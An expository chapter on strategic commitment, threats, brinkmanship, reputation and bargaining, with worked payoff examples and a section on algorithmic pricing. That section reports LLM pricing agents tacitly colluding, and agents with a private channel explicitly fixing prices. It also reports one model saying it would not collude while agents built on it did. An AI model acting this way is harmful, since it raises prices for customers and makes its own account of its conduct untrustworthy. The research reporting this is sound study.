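Suppose a firm chooses whether to build a large or a small plant, and a rival then decides whether to stay small or expand. The firm's payoff is listed first.

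| | Rival stays small | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Large plant** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Small plant** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The firm would earn 1 more with a small plant, whatever the rival does. But if the rival can see the plant, it will stay small when the plant is large and expand when the plant is small. The firm therefore builds the large plant and earns 5 instead of 4.

Now suppose the rival relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If the rival were certain that the firm would build a large plant, it would treat any report of a small plant as an error and stay small. The firm could then build a small plant and collect 6. So the firm cannot be certain to build the large plant in any equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomness, the firm builds small, the rival expands, and each gets 4, as they would if they moved at the same time.

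In Chicken, this kind of error does less harm. The outcome in which one driver holds and the other yields is already an equilibrium when they move at the same time, so it survives the error. But the equilibrium with the roles reversed survives too, because a driver who firmly expects the other to yield will dismiss a report of a missing steering wheel as a mistake.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In the plant example, suppose the firm builds large 99% of the time. A report of a small plant is then equally likely to be true or false, so the rival is indifferent between its two moves. If the rival expands after about 51% of such reports, and never after a report of a large plant, the firm is indifferent between the two plant sizes, and the strategies form an equilibrium.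 The firm earns an average of 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens also found that a theory of equilibrium selection combining elements of two earlier theories picks out this equilibrium.

Later work mostly supports the reply. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in nearly all games of this kind, with any number of players, small errors leave at least one of the original outcomes nearly intact. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the second player in a contest pay for more accurate information, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different reliability of the second player's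 information. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's result. In practice, a rival who has already decided what to believe seems to be a greater danger than small errors.

A player may also commit to a set of odds. Suppose the firm binds itself to a lottery that selects the large plant slightly more than half the time, and the rival must choose knowing the odds but not the result. The rival still does better by staying small, and the firm earns about 5.5, more than it could get by committing to either plant. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a player who can commit to odds never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. Committing to a single action offers no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce one move loses every time, while a player who announces equal odds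 breaks even.

### Ways of tying one's hands

The most direct way to commit is to destroy the tempting option. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, he beached his ships so that his soldiers could not retreat. Slantchev also concludes from such stories that one should leave an opponent a way to retreat. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans do the opposite when they repeatedly try to burn the ships that the invading Greeks would need to get home.

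A party can commit itself to a response by leaving the decision to a machine or a fixed rule. Many countries have trade laws that automatically impose a tariff when another country subsidizes its exports. Automatic retaliation with weapons is far more dangerous, because any alarm sensitive enough to detect every attack will sometimes go off by mistake. During the Cold War, the United States kept part of its bomber force in the air and, in a crisis, sent the planes towards their targets. Under its fail-safe rule, they had to turn back at a point outside Soviet territory unless they received an explicit order to attack. The rule made an accidental war less likely by making the response less automatic.

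A government can also make sure that it will want to carry out its threat. The American troops stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War were too few to stop a Soviet invasion. But an invading army would have had to kill thousands of them, which would have made it hard for any American president to stay out of the war.

#### Contracts and penalties

In Schelling's best-known contract, a buyer bets on the price of a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to him but for which he wants to pay only 16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Paying 17,000 would then cost him 22,000, more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the contract and truthfully say that he won't pay more than 16,000. Any penalty above 4,000 would be enough, because he would gain less than 4,000 by buying at any price above 16,000.

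The bet's weak point is the third party, who gets nothing if the seller accepts 16,000. The seller can therefore bargain with the third party instead, offering a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at 16,000 if the third party refuses. The buyer can make cancellation harder by betting with many people at once, or with someone the seller can't easily reach.

#### Staking one's name

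Where the law doesn't enforce such contracts, a player can put a reputation at risk, though how much that reputation is worth depends on future dealings. A union that bargains with many employers, for example, can say that a concession to one would weaken it against all the others. Such a commitment needs a principle behind it. Schelling doubted that anyone could be firmly committed to a wage of $2.0714 an hour, since $2.0244 would do almost as well. But a union can commit itself to "wages must rise with the cost of living", even if that works out to $2.0714.

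### Public statements and audience costs

Before wage talks, union leaders sometimes tell their members that the employer can afford 2 dollars an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would accept less. An employer hoping to settle at 1.60 then faces leaders who might lose their posts if they agree. Schelling noted that governments do the same when they arouse public opinion before international talks. Such a statement binds its maker only if the public can also see the final terms, so an opponent may insist on secrecy to weaken it.

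In 1994 Fearon built a theory of international crises on this mechanism. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer politically at home, and Fearon called this harm *audience costs*. In his model, audience costs grow as a crisis continues, until one side would rather fight than retreat. Leaders who would face high audience costs can therefore make more believable threats. Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage, since their voters can more easily punish a leader.

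Audience costs are hard to measure from historical records, because leaders who expect them will avoid threats they might have to abandon. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz measured them with a survey experiment on more than a thousand American adults. Participants read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out of the conflict from the start. In the other, the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, although the invaded country fared no better in the first. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

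Studies of real crises have found much less support for audience costs. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders prefer vague threats, which leave room for retreat, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sound than about whether it matches earlier words. These findings are compatible with Tomz's experiment, which is good evidence that voters dislike empty threats. But that dislike makes a threat more credible only if the foreign government notices it and thinks it large enough to outweigh the harm of a war, and a loss of 16 points in the polls may not be enough.

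### Threats left to chance

Some threats are not credible because carrying them out would do too much harm to the threatener. Few people would believe that a government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small island, because it would destroy itself too. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can be irrevocably bound to carry it out, pledge something that would be lost by backing down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational to do, or appear irrational, which is easiest for people who are irrational.

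Schelling suggested threatening a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. If one of two people in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might capsize even though neither wants it to. The outcome must be partly out of the threatener's control. If the threatener can decide at the last moment whether to tip the boat, the threat is weak, because the other will expect them not to.

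The size of the risk can be calculated. Suppose the target holds something worth 10 to either side, and a disaster would cost each side 40. The threatener demands the object and arranges that a refusal will lead to disaster with probability *r*. Complying costs the target 10, and refusing costs 40*r* on average. The target does better to comply if

40*r* > 10, or *r* > 1/4

A risk just above 1/4 is therefore enough, and certain disaster would be four times as much as the threatener needs. The excess would not matter if the threat were sure to work. But the target may fail to receive the message, may already be committed to refusing, or may have quite different aims from those the threatener assumed. Let *P* be the probability of a refusal for any such reason. The threatener's average gain is

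10(1 − *P*) − 40*rP*

This is positive for *P* below 1/2 when *r* is 1/4, but only for *P* below 1/5 when disaster is certain (*r* = 1).

| Chance of refusal | Average gain, risk just above 1/4 | Average gain, certain disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | −5 |
| 50% | 0 | −15 |

The smallest sufficient risk is best here because the chance of refusal doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Schelling acknowledged that this is a special assumption. Suppose instead that 30% of targets refuse because the object is worth 20 to them. A risk just above 1/2 would persuade them too, and the threatener would gain the full 10 every time. A threatener who is unsure how much the target cares therefore has a reason to threaten more than the minimum risk.

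Creating the risk may also cause the disaster before the target can comply. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up to force an armed hitchhiker to throw away his gun, but the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood the demand. In the worked case, if the target is sure to comply, a 5% chance of such an accident would reduce the threatener's gain from 10 to 7.5.

#### Critical risk

The threshold of 1/4 is an example of what Ellsberg called a *critical risk*, the probability of disaster that leaves a player indifferent between two courses of action. For the target of a threat it is

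cost of complying / cost of disaster = 10/40

A target with more to lose by complying has a higher critical risk and is harder to intimidate. A worse disaster lowers the critical risk.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also applied the term "critical risk" to the decision whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack out of fear that the other side is about to do so. Suppose striking first would leave the Soviet Union 60 points worse off than peace, and being struck first would leave it 100 points worse off. Its leaders would prefer to wait unless they thought the chance of an American attack was above 60%, which is the critical risk. Suppose the United States then places missiles in Europe that could do great damage if it fired them first, but that a surprise attack could easily destroy. Being struck first might now leave the Soviet Union 150 points worse off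 than peace, while striking first would be little worse than before. The critical risk falls to 40%, so a less convincing false alarm could start a war. Missiles on submarines, which an attacker can't easily destroy, make striking first worse for the attacker and so raise the critical risk. Unlike a blackmailer, who wants the target's critical risk to be low, a country that fears a surprise attack should want its opponent's to be high.

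A single threshold is also too simple for a crisis in which neither side knows how much risk the other will bear. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) treats critical risk more rigorously by modelling a nuclear crisis as a series of moves under private information. It reports several inconsistencies in earlier analyses, some of which had concluded that the more resolute side would prevail. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, finds that coercive pressure is likely to fail when the same players will bargain again. A target who gives in once reveals weakness and can expect worse offers afterwards, and so loses more than the object at stake by complying.

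#### The Cuban missile crisis

*Brinkmanship* is the deliberate creation of a shared risk of disaster. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) studies the crisis of October 1962, when American planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers at first considered only air strikes or an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left the next dangerous step to the Soviet Union, and announced it on television on 22 October.

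The blockade created risks that neither government fully controlled. The Soviet leadership told its commander in Cuba to respond to any attack with every means except nuclear weapons. It twice drafted orders authorizing him to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, but cancelled them both times. Neither side's forces acted as cautiously as the politicians would have liked, and on 27 October an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over the island.

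Kennedy had set no deadline, which weakened the pressure on the Soviet Union and allowed it to look for better terms. Dixit and colleagues therefore treat the crisis as Chicken played out over time, with both sides running risks, and estimate a high risk of nuclear war. The Soviet leaders had decided before Kennedy's speech not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October they were willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The Americans didn't know this, and two days later they were planning an air strike for the start of the following week.

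## Repeated dealings and reputation: threats and promises that nobody enforces

Most threats and promises are not backed by a law, a penalty or an irreversible move. Future dealings can still make them credible if whoever made them would lose something by not carrying them out. For example, a supplier delivers good steel this month because a cheated customer would buy elsewhere next month. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate in a single encounter, but most other players need to expect another one.

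### Cooperation under the threat of retaliation

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section with no fixed last round. Each cooperates until either one defects, then defects in every later round. With a discount factor δ, as in Rubinstein's model, a payoff of *x* in every round is worth *x*/(1 − δ) in total.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

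3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore δ ≥ 1/2. In terms of the conventional letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A larger temptation T raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment (a lower P) reduces it. The discount factor can also include the chance that the relationship ends. Two players who don't mind waiting can cooperate in this way if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round.

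The threat is credible because once a player expects the other to defect for ever, defecting is the best reply. The pair of strategies is therefore subgame perfect, whereas the incumbent's threat to fight an entrant it would rather tolerate is not credible.

Under permanent retaliation, one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. The players could instead return to cooperation after a few rounds of mutual defection, but this requires more patience. Three rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.54, and two are enough if it is at least about 0.62. One round is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round can't outweigh a gain of 2 now. Talking can weaken the threat, because after a defection both players would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear.

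### The folk theorem

Retaliation can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists in the 1950s all knew it but nobody had published it. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Chicken. The theorem states that if some pattern of play gives every player an average payoff above their minimax payoff, then players who are patient enough can get those same average payoffs in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game.

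The original folk theorem allowed punishments that the punisher would not want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that with two players the theorem also holds for subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out such punishments. After any deviation, both players keep each other's payoffs low for a set number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either player shirks the punishment, it starts again. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

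The theorem is so general that it permits almost any outcome. Suppose player 2 cooperates in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma while player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Player 1 averages about 4 and player 2 about 1.5. Player 2 still prefers this to permanent defection, which yields 1. If both discount factors are at least 0.85, neither player gains by departing from the pattern. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. So the theorem shows how cooperation can survive without enforcement, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than exploitation or permanent mutual defection. Habit, talk or a focal point has to determine which equilibrium the players reach.

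### The chain-store problem

These results all require that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the Prisoner's Dilemma ends after exactly 100 rounds, both players defect in the last one because retaliation is no longer possible. Cooperating in round 99 then can't earn any reward, so both players defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In 1978 Selten showed that the same argument seems to rule out a reputation for toughness. A chain store has a monopoly in 100 towns and faces a different potential entrant in each, one town at a time. In every town, the payoffs are those of Rasmusen's market-entry game. The chain earns 300 if the entrant stays out, 50 if they share the market and 0 if it fights, while the entrant gets 0, 40 or −10 respectively. The chain will share the last market, since there is nobody left to scare off. The last entrant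 knows this whatever happened earlier, so fighting in the 99th town would achieve nothing, and the chain shares there too. By backward induction, all 100 firms enter and the chain never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption by having entrants think there is a small chance that the chain is *tough*, meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing even in a single town. An ordinary chain then has a reason to behave like a tough one.

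An entrant that expects a fight with probability *q* gets 40(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 40 − 50*q* on average, so it stays out if *q* is above 0.8. In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so *q* there is the entrant's estimate of the probability that the chain is tough.

In the town before that, suppose the probability of toughness is *p*, somewhere below 0.8. If an ordinary chain always fought there, a fight would reveal nothing and the last entrant would come in anyway. If an ordinary chain never fought, a fight would prove toughness, and an ordinary chain would do well to fake it. In equilibrium it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the probability of toughness to exactly 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight must then be *p*/0.8. The entrant stays out if this is above 0.8, which means that *p* only has to exceed 0.8², or 0.64. Each extra town multiplies the threshold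 by 0.8 again, so with *n* towns left, the entrant stays out if

*p* > 0.8ⁿ

With 31 towns left, the threshold falls below one in a thousand. If the entrants start with a suspicion of one in a thousand, the first 70 stay out, and an ordinary chain keeps its monopoly in those towns without fighting anyone. In Kreps and Wilson's numerical example, an even chance of a fight is enough to deter an entrant, so the same suspicion works with only ten or so towns left. The chain must also care enough about later towns. With Rasmusen's payoffs, an ordinary chain with a discount factor below 1/6 would give in to the first entrant.

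Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced Selten's paradox to the very strong assumption that every entrant knows the chain prefers to share, knows that the other entrants know it, and so on without end. Without this assumption, past fights can be evidence about future ones. In the paper's model, the entrants suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, fights become very rare, but the fear of them continues to deter entry.

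Milgrom and Roberts cite as a possible real case the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into eastern American cities where Maxwell House was established. They think these price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York. If so, Maxwell House benefited in a market where no price war took place, which also makes its motive for fighting hard to prove.

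Each reputation model predicts nearly unique behaviour, unlike the folk theorem, but the prediction depends on which kind of unbending player the others think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that by choosing a suitable kind of "irrationality", however improbable, a theorist can come as close as desired to any outcome the folk theorem allows, even in a game with a fixed end. Rivals might plausibly suspect a chain store of being tough, but theorists have to justify such assumptions case by case.

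### When both sides may be obstinate

A chain that fights to look tough may meet an entrant that keeps coming back to look tough too. Kreps and Wilson found that such a contest becomes a drawn-out game of Chicken, in which each side keeps losing money in the hope that the other will give in first. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) turned this contest into a theory of bargaining.

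Two players divide a surplus of 1. Each is *obstinate* with a small probability. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. All other players are flexible but can imitate an obstinate one. If offers can follow each other quickly, a flexible player can in effect only stick to the opening demand or accept the other side's. Proposing a compromise would reveal flexibility. The other player, who might still be obstinate, would then hold out, and the proposer would soon have to give in completely.

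#### How fast the players concede

Let the demands be α₁ and α₂, which add up to more than 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be the players' interest rates, which measure impatience. By giving in, player 1 gets 1 − α₂. Waiting for a short time d*t* costs player 1 the interest on that amount, r₁(1 − α₂)d*t*. Meanwhile, player 2 gives in with probability λ₂d*t*, where λ₂ is player 2's *concession rate*. Player 1 would then get α₁ instead of 1 − α₂, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

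λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1)

If player 2 conceded faster than this, player 1 would always wait a little longer, and if player 2 conceded more slowly, player 1 would give in at once. Player 1 is willing to do either only at this rate, and the same reasoning gives λ₁.

If both players demand 0.6 and both interest rates are 0.1 a year, each side's concession rate is

0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 a year

The two players' combined rate of concession is therefore 0.4 a year, so the average wait is about two and a half years. A flexible player is always indifferent between waiting and conceding at once, so expects no more than the payoff of 0.4 from conceding immediately. When obstinacy is rare, the two players together expect 0.8, and delay destroys the remaining fifth of the surplus. Both would have done better with an even split on the first day, which would have given them 0.5 each.

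The longer a player holds out, the more likely they seem to be obstinate. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being obstinate, any flexible player will have given in after −ln(0.01)/0.2 years, or about 23 years, so anyone still holding out then is certainly obstinate. Two obstinate players never agree, but they meet in only one case in 10,000.

#### Greed as a weakness

When the two players' demands are unequal, one player usually has to concede at the start with some probability. Both players must become certain at the same moment that the other will never yield, because a flexible player who knew this would concede immediately. The player with the lower concession rate builds credibility more slowly and would convince the other too late. To make up for this, that player, if flexible, sometimes concedes at the start, which makes not conceding stronger evidence of obstinacy.

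Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a formula for how often this happens. The table applies it to a case where player 2 demands 0.6 and each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate and an interest rate of 0.1. The last two columns show what a flexible player expects.

| Player 1's demand | Concession at the very start | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
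|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Player 2, in 60% of cases | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | Player 1, in 68% of cases | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Player 1 gains nothing by raising its demand from 0.6 to 0.7, and player 2 benefits. Lowering the demand to 0.5 helps both players. When one player asks for less, the other loses more by waiting, so the player who asked for less can concede at a higher rate and gain credibility sooner.

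Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes rare, if obstinate players might insist on many different demands. A flexible player can then pick a demand modest enough to win quickly, and the division approaches that of Rubinstein's model with frequent offers, in which player 1 gets r₂/(r₁ + r₂). But if 0.6 is the only demand that either side could plausibly insist on, the average wait stays at two and a half years no matter how rare obstinacy becomes. In this theory, long deadlocks happen when there are too few believable positions between the two demands, or when there is a real chance that somebody will never move.

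Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Some participants imitated these types, as the theory predicts. Others opened with demands low enough to accommodate an obstinate type, a behaviour the basic model leaves out.

### Price wars as an unspoken threat

Rival sellers face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, prices can stay high without any agreement. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It is difficult to prosecute in the United States, where courts have generally looked for an express agreement.

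Pricing software has made the problem more pressing. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two copies of a simple learning program set prices in a simulated market. The program used *Q-learning*, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. Each copy learned to answer a price cut with cuts of its own and then return gradually to a high price, though nobody had programmed it to retaliate. The result was an important proof of concept, but as a practical tool the program took a long time to train and competitors could easily exploit it.

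#### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent built on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the agents set their prices at the same time, and then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They had no other way to communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

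Each unit cost 1 to make. In a single-period equilibrium, each firm would charge 1.47 and earn about 22. At the monopoly price of 1.92, which maximises their joint profit, each would earn about 34. A firm that undercut a rival charging 1.92 could earn about 41 for one period. The formula for permanent retaliation therefore implies that two firms could sustain the monopoly price with any discount factor above (41 − 34)/(41 − 22), or a little under 0.4.

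The agents consistently settled on prices above 1.47. When their instructions warned them not to undermine profitability, their profits came close to the monopoly level. Another version of the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and the average price was about 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the version that warned about profitability. The average price was 1.79, so the problem persisted with a much more capable model. A seller might not have discovered this by asking in advance, since ChatGPT, when asked directly, said it would not help to collude.

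The evidence that fear of retaliation kept prices up is good but incomplete. Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs to a chosen period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a new price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup, so this concern does affect prices, although one sentence has only a small effect. The agents also retaliated, but mildly. For each 1.00 by which its rival's price had been lower, an agent lowered its next price by about 0.10 with the first version of the instructions and by only 0.02 with the other.

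A test of patience fits the theory less well. If the threat of later losses sustains high prices, sellers who care less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price hardly changed. The instruction was vague, since an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would prefer earlier profit and could still collude fully. Even so, the agents may be following a general belief that price wars are bad for business rather than weighing today's gain against later losses.

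#### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a regulator could not prevent tacit collusion just by banning programs that retaliate. They considered a seller that uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which learns from experience until no single fixed price would have earned more. A second seller then chooses a pricing rule based on its own profit.

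Suppose customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 100, and the product costs nothing to make. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. But suppose seller 2 tosses a coin every day to decide whether to charge 100 or 49. If seller 1 charges 99, it makes the sale on half of the days and averages 49.5. If it charges 48, it sells every day but earns only 48. Seller 1 therefore learns to charge 99. Seller 2 sells on the days when it charges 49 and averages 24.5, and customers pay 74 on average. Seller 2 can't be threatening seller 1, because it never reacts to what seller 1 does.

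Seller 2 can do better by mixing many low prices, which brings both sellers' average earnings to about 37. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that such a pair of rules can be an equilibrium, in which neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. Their numerical results suggest that prices stay at or above about 74% of the monopoly level.

The computer scientist Jason Hartline disputes that this is collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, he argues that collusion requires two parties who could each refuse. He would allow only algorithms that meet a stricter test, *no swap regret*. An algorithm passes if it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If both sellers pass, prices become competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that an audit of both sellers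 would catch the one that tosses coins, because it could have earned more by undercutting its rival. But as Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine, being "kind of dumb" has never been illegal, so the coin-tosser has broken no existing rule.

#### With and without private messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is ordinary price-fixing, and unlike tacit collusion, it left messages that a prosecutor could use as evidence.

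Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if competition had driven prices down to cost. The agents may also have matched prices because they think alike, rather than because they feared retaliation. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice independently. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

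## Counter-moves: how threats and commitments are answered

A binding threat, a steering wheel thrown away in a game of chicken, and a reputation for toughness all work by making giving in the other player's best option. A player who sees this coming can often change the situation first or find a reply that the threatener overlooked.

Suppose the target owns something worth 10 to either player, and the threatener can bind itself to do harm unless the target hands it over. Making the threat costs the threatener 1. Carrying it out costs the threatener another 5 and the target 30. The tree has three endings, with the threatener's payoff first:

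- The threatener makes no threat: 0, 0
- The threatener makes the threat
  - The target complies: 9, −10
  - The target refuses and suffers the harm: −6, −30

The target prefers −10 to −30, so it complies and the threatener gains 9. If the target were sure to refuse, the threatener would lose 6 and would do better not to make the threat. A threatener who puts the chance of refusal at *P* expects 9(1 − *P*) − 6*P* = 9 − 15*P*, which is positive if *P* is below 60%. A counter-move therefore protects the target only if the threatener thinks it likely enough.

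### Becoming unreachable

A target who never receives a demand can't obey it. This removes the branch of the game tree on which the target complies, so a threatener who knows the demand won't arrive does better to make no threat. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen, who are unreachable in a similar sense. A shop can get the same protection from a safe with a time lock, because the staff couldn't open it for a robber even if they wanted to.

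Like any commitment, the lock works only if the other side knows about it, so the shop should put up a notice. However, being unreachable in a negotiation blocks offers as well as threats.

### Refusing in advance

A target who can still hear the threat may bind itself never to give in. This works if the threatener learns of the commitment before making a binding threat. If the threatener was bound first, the commitment raises the target's loss from 10 to 30.

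Some threateners may also go ahead regardless, because they don't believe the vow or want something other than the object. Let *q* be the chance of this. A bound target loses 30*q* on average, while a target who always gives in loses 10, so the vow helps the target only if *q* is below 1/3, the ratio Ellsberg called the critical risk.

Many governments refuse to pay ransom for this reason. Italy went further in 1991 with a law that freezes the assets of a kidnapped person's family. The freeze makes it harder for relatives to pay in secret, but it also gives them a reason not to tell the police.

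Evidence on whether refusing concessions deters kidnapping is mixed. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged further kidnappings. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no clear link between a Western country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken, but hostages from countries that refused to pay fared much worse. Both findings can hold if kidnappers seize any foreigner they can and check nationality later. Each payment would then encourage kidnapping in general, but one country's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens.

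### Reducing the harm or raising the cost

The target refuses once the threatened harm is below 10. Cutting it from 30 to 15 does not change the target's choice in this tree, because the target still loses less by giving in. Partial protection helps more when the threatener can choose how much money to demand, since a target facing a harm of 15 will pay at most 15. Firms that keep good backups lose less when criminals lock their files. But a threatener can sometimes make up for the reduced harm by adding a new one, and some criminals have responded to backups by also stealing the data and threatening to publish it.

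Making a binding threat more damaging for the threatener to carry out has no effect if the target is certain to comply, because the threatener never has to carry it out. With a 20% chance of refusal, however, the threatener expects to gain 6 if it loses 5 by carrying out the threat, and to lose 3 if it loses 50. This measure therefore works best when combined with helping the target bear the harm, because the target is then more likely to refuse and each refusal hurts the threatener more.

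### Steps too small to punish

Schelling illustrates what negotiators call *salami tactics* with a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems to justify a punishment.

Suppose a country would lose 5 by fighting to save territory worth 10. A rival who takes all of it at once can expect a fight. If the rival takes ten slices worth 1 each, the owner would lose 5 by fighting for any one of them, and may let them all go. An owner who looks ahead should treat the first slice as if all 10 were at stake, but only if fighting now would stop the rival from taking the rest. The rival risks misjudging which slice will provoke a response.

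The owner can answer each small step with a small punishment. But Schelling pointed out that being ready to fight limited wars makes a country's threat of massive retaliation less believable, because the country has a less destructive option.

A player can also act before the other has made any threat. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island, and each then told the other to drop its claim. After such a *fait accompli*, the other side must threaten to take something back rather than just defend what it has. Evidence on threats between states suggests that this can be harder.

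### Leaving a way out

A threatener who has staked its reputation may carry out a threat it regrets making. If the threatener in the tree isn't strictly bound but would lose 8 in reputation by backing down, it prefers to carry out the threat after a refusal and lose 5. It backs down if the target can give it an excuse that reduces the loss of reputation to 2. The excuse might be a promise that requires little sacrifice from the target, such as the American promise not to invade Cuba. Schelling wrote that an enemy must have some "tolerable recourse" if he is not to react like a trapped lion.

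The target shouldn't offer an excuse worth more than 3 to the threatener. The threatener has already spent 1 on the threat and loses 2 in reputation, so a more valuable excuse would make the whole episode profitable. Others may then make threats in the hope of a similar concession.

### Threatening in return

In Nash's theory, the target of a threatened lawsuit could restore an even split by threatening to sue in return. In the game tree, a counter-threat works if the player who made the first threat can still choose whether to carry it out after a refusal, because the counter-threat makes carrying it out worse for that player. If that player is already committed to carrying it out, the counter-threat comes too late, and both players may suffer the harm from both threats.

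A counter-threat also has to be credible. Once a target has suffered the harm, it may gain nothing by using more resources to retaliate. A country that wants to deter threats in this way therefore needs a commitment to retaliate, or a reputation for it, before the first threat.

### Howard's metagames

Backward induction takes only two steps in the basic tree, but each counter-move lengthens the tree. Each counter-move also gives the threatener a reason to move earlier. For example, if the threatener expects the target to bind itself on Monday, it may bind itself on Sunday. The theory gives the right choices once the order of moves is fixed, but many real disputes have no fixed order.

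The mathematician Nigel Howard tried to avoid this problem in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) by letting players choose policies instead of moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 can choose from four policies: always cooperate, always defect, match player 1's move, or do the opposite. This first *metagame* is not enough to produce cooperation, because player 2 can gain by switching from "match" to "always defect".

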